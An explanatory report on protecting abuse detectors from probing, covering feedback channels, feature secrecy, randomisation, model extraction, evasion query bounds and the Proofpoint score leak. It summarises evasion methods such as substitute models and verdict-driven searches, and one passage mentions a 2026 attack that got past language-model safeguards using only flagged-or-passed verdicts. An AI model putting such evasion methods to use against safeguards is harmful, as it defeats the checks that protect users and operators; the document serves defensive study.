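# Hiding features and randomising feedback to protect abuse detectors from probing

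## Abuse detectors and the channel attackers share with users

An abuse detector is a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) that an online service uses to separate abusive inputs from legitimate ones. Email providers use detectors against spam, payment companies against fraud, and social networks against fake accounts. Older detectors followed rules that experts wrote. Many current detectors learn the distinction from labelled examples, which helps them catch variants that nobody wrote a rule for.

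Unlike most classifiers, abuse detectors have opponents who adapt to them. A spammer whose message is caught will edit it and send it again. Services have tried to make this harder by keeping the detector's workings secret, adding randomness to its decisions, and delaying or withholding feedback about which messages were caught. Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy as a form of protection, but whether that distrust is fair here depends largely on what an attacker can learn just by using the service.

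### From features to verdict

A detector first measures features, which are properties of the input such as the words in a message, the sender's IP address (the numerical address of an internet connection) or the number of messages the account sent in the past hour. It then uses them to compute a score, a numerical estimate of abuse. If the score exceeds a threshold the operator set, the detector acts. The verdict is the yes-or-no outcome for one input.

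*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes how SpamBayes, a spam filter with public source code, scores each word by how often it appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail. The filter then combines the word scores into one score for the message, assuming for simplicity that the words are independent. Two thresholds divide the range of message scores into spam, legitimate mail and a middle band labelled "unsure". According to *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), the only distinction that matters in most systems is whether the user ever sees the message.

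A detector can err by flagging an honest input, which is a false positive, or by passing an abusive one, which is a false negative. Suppose that a messaging service carries 1,000,000 messages a day and that 1% of them are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive messages and flags 0.5% of the honest ones.

| Messages per day (invented) | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 9,500 | 500 (false negatives) | 10,000 |
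| Honest | 4,950 (false positives) | 985,050 | 990,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only one honest message in 200, but honest messages outnumber abusive ones 99 to 1, so about a third of the messages it flags (4,950 of 14,450) come from honest senders. Any action the service takes against flagged messages also affects these people. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 500 missed messages but flag more honest ones. Barreno and colleagues count both errors as security failures, since a filter that blocks legitimate traffic denies people the service it should protect. Huang and colleagues add that a user who loses enough legitimate mail to a filter will probably switch it off, and will then see the spam as well.

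### The shared channel

An attacker can study the invented service's detector without breaking into the service. The attacker opens an account, sends test messages, or probes, through the same interface that honest users have, and watches what happens to each probe. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) describes attackers who pose as ordinary client users and see only whether the system accepts or rejects what they submit. According to the paper, encryption and access control are little help because these attackers have no more access than a customer. Such attacks are hard to detect for the same reason, since a probe looks like any other message when it arrives.

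This interface is the shared channel, and it carries feedback as well as inputs. Feedback is anything an outsider can observe that depends on the verdict or the score. Even a little feedback can reveal a lot. In an example from Sethi and Kantardzic, two emails differ in a single word. If the filter stops one and passes the other, the sender learns that the word affects the verdict.

The service cannot give feedback only to honest people. Suppose it shows a notice whenever it blocks a message. On an average day, 4,950 honest senders learn that something went wrong and can complain or rephrase. The same notice appears on 9,500 abusive messages, and attackers can use it to see which drafts to revise. If the service could tell the two groups apart, it would already have a better detector and would use it to decide which messages to block.

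The number of probes an attacker needs depends on what the attacker already knows. A detector's decision boundary divides the inputs it passes from those it flags. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) considers a system that answers "Request denied". An attacker with no idea what type of boundary the system uses might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025), recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In the invented service, 1,000 probes would be 0.1% of a day's traffic.

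That figure does not carry over directly to abuse detection. Huang and colleagues observe that a real attacker cannot submit an arbitrary combination of features, but has to write an actual email that produces it, and no such email may exist. The attacker can also lose an account when a probe is flagged, and Sethi and Kantardzic assume that an attacker can make only a limited number of probes before the defender notices or the attacker's resources run out. However, theoretical results usually count the queries needed to find a nearly optimal evasion, while a spammer can stop at the first one that is good enough.

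Probing does not change the detector. Attackers can also try to corrupt the examples a detector learns from, so that it learns the wrong distinction. That is a separate problem with its own defences, although the early literature treats the two together.

### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

Attackers who probe a detector may be making targeted or indiscriminate attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs one particular abusive input to get through with few changes. For example, a fraudster on the invented service may need to get one specific payment request to one specific victim. In an indiscriminate attack, any abusive input will do, as when a spammer has forty versions of an advertisement and will send whichever one passes. Barreno and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum, and many real campaigns must fall somewhere between.

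The difference matters when choosing a defence. A targeted attack depends on how the detector classifies one input or a handful of inputs, so even a small movement of the decision boundary can make it fail. The same movement barely affects the spammer with forty versions, because a change that blocks one version may let another through. Extra versions do make the spammer somewhat easier to detect, since a large number of trial messages can itself look anomalous (Barreno et al., 2010).

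Research has focused more on the targeted case. Sethi and Kantardzic complain that most studies assume an attacker who gives up once evasion requires large changes to the original input, and that the field has largely ignored determined attackers who will accept any success. A defence that works well against the first kind of attacker may therefore be untested against the second.

### Kerckhoffs's principle, keys and features

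The distrust of secrecy goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the famous second requirement, which is that a system must not require secrecy and that the enemy must be able to steal it "without causing trouble". The third is that the correspondents must be able to change the keys easily. Kerckhoffs's principle in its modern form is that the security of a cipher must rest on the choice of key alone, and that designers should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon, who laid the theoretical basis for the study of ciphers, expressed the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

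The opposite practice is called security through obscurity. MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as relying on a mechanism that anyone can defeat once they learn its algorithms or key data. According to the entry, which MITRE last revised in October 2026, obscurity can be a small part of a layered defence because it makes more work for an attacker, but it is a significant risk as the main protection.

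Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, explains why the principle fits some systems better than others. If a design is secure only while some detail stays hidden, that detail is part of the key. Cryptographers can compress everything that must stay hidden into one short key, but an airline's safety depends on dozens of separate secrets, such as the rules for choosing which passengers to search, and exposing any one of them may be enough to compromise it. Schneier concludes that such systems are inherently fragile and that their designers should keep as few secrets as possible. He adds that a system that would survive publication need not be published, and that secrecy is sensible where outsiders could not improve the design but enemies could exploit it.

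A detector resembles the airline more than the cipher because its potential secrets do not behave like keys. These secrets include the list of features, the weight of each, the thresholds and the training examples. Any random key of the same length works as well as any other, so the owner can replace a leaked key at once without weakening future security. A feature is useful only because abuse and honest use differ on it. That difference depends on how people behave, so an operator cannot generate a new feature on demand.

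Suppose the invented service relies heavily on how many strangers an account writes to in an hour. If spammers learn this, they can slow down to avoid detection. If the operator then drops the feature and the catch rate falls from 95% to 85%, another 1,000 abusive messages get through each day. If the operator keeps it, the feature still catches careless spammers and slows down those who adapt, so it keeps some value after the leak. But the operator can't simply replace it, as it could a leaked cryptographic key.

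Attackers can also learn a detector's features without a leak. Sethi and Kantardzic assume that attackers know the features from publications, similar applications or educated guessing. For a spam filter, a dictionary of English words is a reasonable first guess. Huang and colleagues accept that a designer may be able to keep specialised features secret, but warn that many features are standard for their task and that simpler features may approximate the specialised ones. They generally advise assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, but they consider it too pessimistic to be useful to assume that the attacker knows everything.

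Designers of ciphers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions. NIST reports no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and says that designers mostly adopt protections because they appear to work in practice. If attackers discover a detector's hidden features, it therefore has no proven security to fall back on.

### The defences that Barreno and colleagues listed

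A 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues gave an early list of defences for classifiers that face attackers, and it already included the main ideas for resisting probes.

*Information hiding* means keeping the attacker from learning the training data, the features or the state of the detector. The paper that listed this defence also raised doubts about it. Unless attackers know nothing about the problem, some of the training data is not really secret, and the paper called it unclear how much a defender gains by guarding that data. In the paper's view, hiding the features seemed realistic only for systems with few deployments.

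*Randomisation* means placing the decision boundary partly by chance. An attacker with imperfect feedback must then work harder to get a chosen input across it. The paper made this argument about attackers who tamper with training, and its summary of defences extended it to targeted probing. It did not recommend randomisation against indiscriminate attacks, whether through training or probing. Randomisation also raises the error rate on ordinary traffic, and the paper described the right amount of randomness as an open problem.

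*Disinformation* goes further and gives the attacker a false picture. In its most elaborate version, the defender leads the attacker to believe that the detector has never learned to recognise a certain intrusion. This apparent gap is a trap, or honeypot, and a sudden rise in that type of attack reveals that somebody is probing. A later paper, *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), uses the word more loosely to cover randomisation, honeypots, information hiding and obfuscation, as forms of security by obscurity.

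The list also included a mathematical penalty on overly complex models, which makes tampering with the training data harder. The last entry was searching for attacks in progress, for instance by looking for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary.

Barreno and colleagues introduced all of this as "speculative work" and left its effectiveness in practice to future research. They had tested none of the three main ideas against a live opponent. Four years later, in 2010, the same group was, if anything, less hopeful about randomisation. They wrote that it does not reduce the information an attacker can obtain in principle and only makes the attacker work longer for it, so it probably suits few situations. They also judged it impossible to remove every source of feedback, but thought it worthwhile to limit what remains. In 2011 Huang and colleagues knew of no proven defence against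 evasion. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, still listed as an open question how far randomisation hinders an attacker who trains a substitute model to imitate the detector.

### The choices a defender faces

The operator of the invented service must first list what a sender can observe, because there is no point in protecting a secret that an error message or delivery receipt reveals. The operator must then decide which features can be kept secret and how much accuracy would be lost by doing so. The operator may also randomise the verdict, but must allow for an attacker who sends the same message many times to estimate the odds. Delaying or hiding the response also limits the attacker's feedback, which slows the step in the attack cycle where the attacker adapts.

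These defences do little against an attacker who controls thousands of accounts, so the operator must also decide how to limit and detect probing both within and across accounts. Each day, 4,950 honest messages are subject to the same silence, delay or randomness as the abusive ones. Their senders may need an explanation, and the law may entitle them to one. The operator also needs to measure how much harder the attacker's job has become to decide how much to rely on secrecy and randomness.

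## Listing what an attacker can observe and reducing it

To limit feedback, an operator first needs a complete list of the signals that depend on the verdict or the score. The simplest way to make one is to probe the service as an attacker would:

1. Open several new accounts and send some messages that the detector passes and some that it flags.
2. Compare everything an outsider can see, including what the service tells the sender, what reaches the recipient, how long each step takes, and what the accounts can still do over the following days.
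3. Repeat this with messages that the detector flags for different reasons, and with scores both near the threshold and far from it. Some signals depend on the score even when the verdict stays the same.
4. Follow the messages into systems that the operator does not run, such as customers' mail servers, which may send information back.

Every difference an attacker can observe is feedback, even if nobody meant it as a message to users. The operator can remove this feedback, make it less detailed, or make it the same for every input. If none of these is acceptable, the operator has to assume attackers will use it.

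Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, gives similar advice based on experience with Google's abuse detectors. He recommends keeping feedback minimal, delaying it as long as possible, and never returning detailed error codes or confidence values. He does not measure how much any of these steps helps.

### The signals and what it costs to remove them

| Signal | Can the service remove it? | What honest users lose |
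|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusals | Yes, by dropping messages without notice | They don't learn that a message failed, so they can't rephrase it or complain |
| Error and reason codes | Yes, by using one general code | They don't learn what to fix |
| Scores | Yes | Usually nothing, though administrators lose a diagnostic tool |
| Response times | Mostly | Some speed, or immediate notice of a failure |
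| Usage limits that depend on the score | Yes, by basing limits on other facts | Trusted users may lose their higher limits |
| Delivery to accounts the attacker owns | No | They would lose the mail itself |
| Tracking images in mail | Mostly, by blocking remote images | Pictures don't load until the reader asks for them |

A sender who gets a bare refusal learns only that the detector flagged the message, but a reason code can also reveal which feature was responsible. If the invented service returned "too many new recipients", a spammer would know to slow down rather than change the text. Using one general code hides this detail while still letting honest senders know that their message failed, so it is an easy first change.

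An attacker can learn from response times when the detector does more work on suspicious inputs. Suppose the example service normally answers in 50 milliseconds, but runs a second model for another 250 when the score is close to the threshold. A sender who measures the delay can learn that a message was nearly flagged even though it passed. To prevent this, the service could make everyone wait 300 milliseconds. It could also acknowledge every message at once and run the detector afterwards, but then it could not immediately tell an honest sender that a message was blocked.

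Usage limits can leak the score in a similar way. Suppose the service lets most accounts write to 100 strangers an hour but restricts high-scoring accounts to 20. Any owner can learn which group an account is in by sending messages until they stop going out. A limit based only on facts the owner already knows, such as the account's age, reveals nothing new about the detector. However, the operator then has to give suspicious accounts more freedom or hold honest newcomers to the stricter limit.

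A sender can use a tracking image to learn that a message has arrived. The image is stored on the sender's server, which records a visit when the recipient's mail program loads it. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes his 2004 experiment on POPFile, a spam filter. When he added random words to a spam message without feedback, only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. He then sent 10,000 messages to one user, with a tracking image to show which had arrived, and used the results to find a small set of words that could get a spam message delivered. He considered the attack impractical, and disabling remote images stops it.

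Email tracking can also expose a provider's security systems. Chand, Nikiforakis and Vadrevu (2025), in *Doubly Dangerous*, used email tracking techniques to profile and evade the anti-phishing systems of major email providers. A provider that loads remote content for inspection should consider doing so for every message or for none. If it loads content only when a message looks suspicious, each request to the sender's server partly reveals the detector's score.

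### How Proofpoint's scores leaked

Scores should be the easiest signal to remove, since few users need them, but they can leak through routes the operator has overlooked. Proofpoint's Email Protection is a filter that organisations place in front of their mail servers. It recorded its scores in an email header, a line of technical information that mail programs normally hide. If an outsider wrote to an address that did not exist, the filter could pass the message to the organisation's server, which then returned it to the sender as undeliverable, with the scores still attached.

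Two security researchers, Pearce and Landers, used these scores to imitate the filter. Their published code, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), includes the scored emails and builds a "copy-cat model" from them. The conference programme lists their talk on 7 September 2019 (DerbyCon, *42*, 2019). The official vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), dates from 30 March 2020 and lists versions of the product through 8 September 2019 as affected.

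PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case record from MITRE, describes how researchers bypassed an email filter. They chose a score that generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages, and trained a neural network to predict it from the words in an email. This substitute model let them study on their own computers which words raised or lowered the score. They then wrote malicious emails that received good scores from the real filter and got past it. Once an attacker has a good substitute model, most of the experimenting happens where the service can't see it and limits on probing can't slow it.

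Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company objected that the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. It also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers ran a second detection engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient.

An interim score is still useful to an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final one, so the first objection is not very reassuring. The researchers chose this score because it was related to several others. The second engine is a better defence, since a model of how one recipient's mail is scored may predict another's scores poorly, but it protected only the customers who used it.

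Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it reached their own servers, so that those servers would not return the scores. It also told customers that they could stop adding the header. Customers had mostly used it to see scoring results in other systems, and Proofpoint said that removing it did not change how well the product worked. The leak had therefore given attackers detailed feedback without helping honest senders.

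### What scores and verdicts are worth to an attacker

A linear detector multiplies each of its d features by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, so an attacker has d + 1 unknown numbers to find. Each score gives the attacker one equation, and d + 1 suitably chosen probes are enough to solve for all the unknowns.

Suppose the invented service uses three yes-or-no features and returns the raw score with every message. An attacker sends four probes:

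| Link in message | New account | Mentions payment | Score returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | No | 35 |
| No | Yes | No | 30 |
| No | No | Yes | 55 |

The constant is 10. Subtracting it from the other scores gives weights of 25 for a link, 20 for a new account and 45 for a mention of payment. The attacker can now calculate the score of any combination. For example, a message from an old account that mentions payment and includes a link scores 10 + 25 + 45 = 80. If the threshold is 60, removing the link is enough to get below it, because the score drops to 55. The scores alone do not reveal the threshold, but the attacker can find it from a few verdicts.

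With three yes-or-no features there are only eight combinations, so the attacker saves few probes by using algebra instead of trying them all. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, but 31 probes are still enough for the algebra.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied this method to commercial services that host machine-learning models. Many of these models use logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability p. An attacker who sees p can recover the score by calculating ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the problem linear again. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values at the time.

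The researchers trained models in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's, then copied them through the public interface. Copying two logistic regression models on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 probes, and the slower attack took 149 seconds. Copying two decision trees on BigML, which required a different method, took 1,150 and 4,013 probes. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

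When the researchers withheld the confidence values and used only the predicted labels, they could still copy models to more than 99% agreement, but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many probes. A customer who pays for predictions might not mind, since 100,000 probes would cost $50 at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000. The increase could matter a great deal to a spammer who can lose an account with each flagged probe. The experiments also favoured the attacker because hosting services often let customers enter feature values directly, which a spammer can't do.

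Removing scores and returning only verdicts limits what an attacker can learn from each probe. A score from 1 to 999 can carry almost ten bits of information, while a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one. A verdict carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If a detector flags only 1% of an attacker's probes, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. Attackers who see only verdicts therefore learn the most from probes near the decision boundary, where they can't predict the answer.

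Even so, one bit per probe is often enough for an attacker. Suppose the invented service flags any account that writes to more than a certain number of strangers in an hour, and the attacker knows only that the limit is between 1 and 1,024. Each well-chosen probe can halve the range, so ten probes find the exact limit, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the limit is 300, the attacker might first try 513 strangers, which the detector flags, then 257, which it passes, then 385, which it flags. After seven more probes, only 300 is left. Rounding or hiding other numbers does not help if the attacker can still run this search using the verdict.

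### A spam-filter experiment with and without feedback

The example above has only one unknown number, but a spam filter can have hundreds of thousands. In 2005, Lowd and Meek measured how much feedback helps an attacker against filters of that size (*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*). They studied a simple attack in which a spammer adds words common in legitimate mail.

They trained two types of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. They tested the filters on 10,000 later messages from other users. After they discarded rare features, just under 290,000 remained. Both types of filter add up feature weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes, which SpamBayes also uses, sets each feature's weight separately, while maximum entropy chooses the weights together to predict the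 labels as well as possible.

Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold to flag 10% of legitimate mail. That false-positive rate is high, although some of the apparent errors were messages that users had mislabelled. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

Without feedback, the spammer has to guess which words will help. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Common English words worked, but most lists required more than 1,000 of them per message. Of these guesses, words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in a public archive of spam worked best. The attackers in the experiment could also send test messages and see the verdicts. One method stopped once it had found enough words that helped, while a more thorough method searched for the most effective ones.

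| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added (probes) | Maximum entropy: words added (probes) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First useful words found by probing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Most effective words found by probing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Half of the blocked spam got past either filter with 150 or fewer added words when the attacker had no feedback, and with 30 or fewer when the attacker did. The first figure is somewhat generous to the attacker because it relies on a different word source for each filter, and a spammer without feedback would not know which source to use. Words from Reuters news articles took 112 additions against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. Words from Usenet, an early discussion network, took 149 against maximum entropy and 257 against naive Bayes.

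Feedback also helped attackers much more against the maximum-entropy filter than against naive Bayes. The thorough search cut the number of words an attack needed about seventeenfold for maximum entropy and about fourfold for naive Bayes. The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate and missed 31% less spam, but it gave some individual words very large weights, and probing could find those words. When Lowd and Meek retrained it to keep the weights smaller, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. An operator who compares detectors only on ordinary traffic would miss this difference in vulnerability.

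Whether tens of thousands of probes are worth it to an attacker depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 probes would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The same feedback puts a large service at greater risk because an attacker can use what they learn against many more people. The danger may also be greater than the experiment suggests, because its false-positive rate was high and the filters were more vulnerable in a brief trial at a lower rate of 5%.

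Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the word lists made naive Bayes block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the attack, and maximum entropy block over 99% less. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 messages to the training data, including spam that used these lists, and gave the new messages extra weight. Both filters recovered almost all of their original performance or slightly exceeded it. But this shows only that a filter can learn to recognise attacks already represented in its training data. The defender still has to collect and label examples faster than the attacker can find new words.

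### How many probes the cheapest evasion takes

Lowd and Meek also studied the problem mathematically in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). They consider an attacker who wants to get one particular message through with as few changes as possible. This is a targeted attack, whereas a reusable list of words suits an indiscriminate one.

Let c(x) be 1 if the detector flags input x and 0 if it passes it. A cost function a(x) measures how much less useful x is to the attacker than the ideal message. In the simplest case, the cost is the number of words changed. The attacker starts with one flagged input and one passed input, and can submit any other input to learn its verdict. The target is the minimal adversarial cost, which is the lowest cost of any input that passes:

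MAC = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0

Lowd and Meek call a family of detectors *ACRE learnable* (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some method always finds an input with the minimum cost using a number of probes that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the method guarantees only an input whose cost is at most k times the minimum, the family is *ACRE k-learnable*.

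They proved two results about linear detectors. When the features are continuous and the cost of changing each one is proportional to the size of the change, an attacker can find an evasion whose cost is as close to the minimum as desired. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost, so the attacker only needs to estimate the weights to identify it. When the features are yes-or-no and every change costs the same, an attacker can always find an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum. The attacker can do this without finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict, a problem that is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

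Some detectors resist this kind of search. If a detector passes only two inputs and the attacker knows the one less useful to them, finding the other may take an exponential number of guesses. But such a detector flags nearly everything, so a service with honest users can't use it.

Lowd and Meek tested the method for yes-or-no features on filters trained from the same Hotmail data. Their simulated attacker could change 23,000 English words. The median evasion took 23 changes and 261,000 probes against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 probes against maximum entropy. With lists of only 1,000 words, the median fell to between 9,000 and 25,000 probes, and the evasions needed only slightly more changes. No evasion needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, which is better than the theorem guarantees. The search failed at the first step in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and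 28% of the maximum-entropy runs, because changing words in the body of the message never changed the verdict.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory beyond linear detectors. Its results cover any detector for which either the flagged inputs or the passed inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear detectors and some detectors that flag inputs too far from normal behaviour.

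The number of probes depends on the number of features, D, and on the precision the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker knows that the minimum cost lies between two values whose ratio is G, and wants an evasion within a factor of 1 + ε of it. The number of halving steps needed is

L = log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε)), rounded up

For G = 1,024 and ε = 0.1, L is 7. If there are D = 100 features, the flagged region is convex and cost is the weighted sum of the changes, the simplest method needs at most 2 × D × L = 1,400 probes. A refined method reduces the growth from D × L to L + D√L. No method can guarantee success with fewer than D probes, but this lower bound gives the defender little protection because it grows only in proportion to the number of features.

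If the passed region is the convex one, the known method is much slower. The number of probes grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features, so 100 features would take ten billion probes before constant factors. This still counts as efficient in theory, but no attacker could send that many messages unnoticed. For some other measures of how much the attacker changes a message, the number of probes needed can grow exponentially even when the flagged region is convex. An operator should therefore check how many probes a theoretical attack needs before treating it as practical.

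Nelson and colleagues show that an attacker can find a near-minimal evasion without reconstructing the whole decision boundary, which can take exponentially many probes for general convex regions. A service may therefore keep its model secret and still fail to stop evasion. Their theory assumes that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them, and that the detector does not change or act at random. A real attacker cannot count on any of these conditions.

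Recent systems are much more complex than these filters, but in 2026 *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reported an attack that got past the strongest safeguards companies had deployed on language models, using only whether each probe was flagged. The attack did, however, produce many flagged probes.

### When the attacker has an account

Since an attacker can work from verdicts alone, an operator might try to hide those as well. Graham-Cumming wrote in 2006 that preventing any feedback to spammers "defeats an active attack trivially". His examples of feedback were non-delivery notices, error codes between mail servers, and tracking images, all of which a mail system can suppress.

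The claim is reasonable for a filter that one person trains on their own mail. A stranger who sends test messages to that person learns nothing if no error, bounce or image request comes back. The stranger also can't open an account with the same filter, because the filter depends on the recipient's mail.

Withholding feedback from senders fails when a service applies one detector to everyone. Nelson and colleagues point out that a spammer can open a dummy account with a public email provider, send messages to it and see how the filter treats them. Lowd and Meek assume the same arrangement in their experiments. Even if the provider suppresses every error and blocks every tracking image, the attacker can still check the dummy account. If the message is in the spam folder or missing, the detector probably flagged it. The provider can't withhold this feedback without withholding mail from honest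 recipients.

Other services have the same problem, because an attacker can observe the result that the service exists to deliver. On a social network, an attacker can use one account to check whether another account's posts are visible. A fraudster who controls both the paying and receiving accounts can see whether the money arrives.

Removing the other signals is still worthwhile, because it forces the attacker to maintain receiving accounts and to learn one bit at a time. But it can't prevent evasion by itself. In the 2005 spam experiment, the best guesses made without any feedback still got half of the blocked spam through with 112 or 149 added words.

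A provider can also make an attacker's dummy account less informative by training part of the filter separately for each user. The attacker then learns how the service treats that account, which may differ from how it treats the intended victims. Proofpoint's second engine worked partly this way. However, most people label very few messages. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all Hotmail users for this reason, so a provider that wants more personal filters may have to accept less accurate ones.

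## Choosing which features to keep secret

Attackers can still learn from verdicts after an operator has removed every signal it can, and they learn faster if they know which features to vary. A spammer who doesn't know that the invented service counts messages to strangers may spend weeks rewording an advertisement that keeps getting flagged because of its sending rate. Secrecy can therefore waste an attacker's probes, but a secret can leak without the operator noticing, and hiding a feature doesn't make it harder to change once attackers know about it.

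### How feature secrets leak

Attackers can often guess features from general knowledge. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a website that distinguishes people from automated programs by how they move and click a mouse. An attacker can guess that the time taken to click is one of the features, use public charts of human reaction times to choose values to try, and learn from the site's verdicts which values pass.

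Operators also publish features themselves. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that Facebook uses to find abusive accounts, and gives examples of its features, such as the number of friend requests that an account's friends have sent. The paper is available to people who want to evade such detectors as well as to those who build them.

Staff need to know some of the features to do their work. Facebook's reviewers see hundreds of signals about each account they judge, according to Xu and colleagues. A reviewer could leak useful information without knowing the signals' weights, because an attacker with a list of the signals would know what to vary.

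Code that runs on users' devices exposes the most, because an attacker can own such a device. Google's Chrome browser includes a detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector runs in the browser so that Chrome need not send every page to Google for checking. However, an attacker with a copy can test unlimited pages on it without the operator seeing even the ones it flags. Liang, Su and colleagues used this detector as a case study in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016) because they thought researchers had neglected detectors that run on users' devices.

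Google later added a neural network that examines images of pages. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that attackers could bypass this detector completely with altered pages that still looked convincing. They also proposed two ways to strengthen it. Although Google had replaced the model, attackers could still study the new one in private.

### Attacks that need only the features

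Sethi and Kantardzic tested whether it is safe for attackers to know a detector's features if the weights, training examples and type of model stay secret. They used ten datasets, including three on security problems (spam, network intrusions and mouse movements). Their simulated attacker knew only the number, type and range of the features. It could send 1,000 probes and see a yes-or-no verdict for each.

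One attack worked directly from the verdicts:

1. Try random combinations of feature values until the detector passes one. This took fewer than 50 tries on average for every dataset.
2. Make random changes to inputs that have passed, and keep the new ones that also pass. Make larger changes when most probes pass and smaller ones when most fail.
3. Blend pairs of the inputs collected this way, with small further changes, to produce 2,000 attack inputs.

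The other attack used the probes to train a substitute model. The attacker chose probes close to the boundary, roughly midway between inputs the detector had passed and inputs it had flagged. The attacker then tested attack inputs on the substitute and sent the real detector only those that the substitute passed.

| Data and type of detector | Direct attack: inputs that passed | Substitute model: inputs that passed |
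|---|---|---|
| Average of ten datasets, linear | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| Spam, linear | 93% | 71% |
| Network intrusions, linear | 99% | 93% |
| Mouse movements, linear | 99% | 97% |
| Network intrusions, random forest | 92% | 27% |
| Spam, decision tree | 8% | 11% |

The substitute was often a poor copy. On the network data it classified only 55% of the original examples correctly, yet 93% of the attack inputs it approved also passed the real detector. Even a poor copy can reveal some evasions, and these tend to work on the real detector because both models have learned the same difference between abuse and honest use. Graham-Cumming's attack on the spam filter POPFile had relied on this overlap in 2004. As Barreno and colleagues describe it, he trained a second filter on POPFile's feedback and used it to find words that would fool POPFile.

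Attacks through a substitute were also more varied, which made them harder to block afterwards. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated an operator who blocked anything similar to the first 2,000 attack inputs. On eight of the ten datasets, this stopped none of the next 2,000.

The last row of the table is an important exception. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on its features, and the tree trained on spam tested only a few. Random changes spread across all 57 features mostly missed those few. A random forest, which combines many trees, gave no such protection on the same data, and 99% of the direct attack's inputs passed.

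These percentages probably overstate the danger to a real service, because the experiment did not test whether a working spam message or intrusion could have the feature values it generated. Tests with more realistic attacks show much smaller effects. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) found that easy, realistic changes to phishing websites reduced detection by 3–10%, and that the most realistic attacks did not affect some detectors.

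The experiment also shows that once an attacker has the list of features, secrecy about everything else may add little. It can't show that hiding the list is useless, because the attacker was given it. Probing alone can reveal a feature only if that feature varies between probes. If a spammer sends every test message from new accounts with no contacts, the substitute model may learn a great deal about wording, but it can't learn that the service treats well-connected accounts differently. To find that out, the spammer would first have to build some well-connected accounts.

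### The case for secrecy

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) asked when secrecy helps a defender and when disclosure does. His announcement of the paper contrasts two clichés. Computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. Swire tries to explain how both can be right, using a model that rates conditions as high or low without assigning them numbers.

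One variable in Swire's model, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. According to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a summary of a draft, Swire considered surveillance a case where secrecy helps the defender a great deal. People who don't know that someone is listening have little reason to change how they talk. Secrecy usually helps an abuse detector less, because an attacker who sends a message to a dummy account and checks the result learns something every time. The same service may still have secrets with a low L. For example, if it bans accounts in batches a month after the abuse, their owners may struggle to work out which actions led to the bans.

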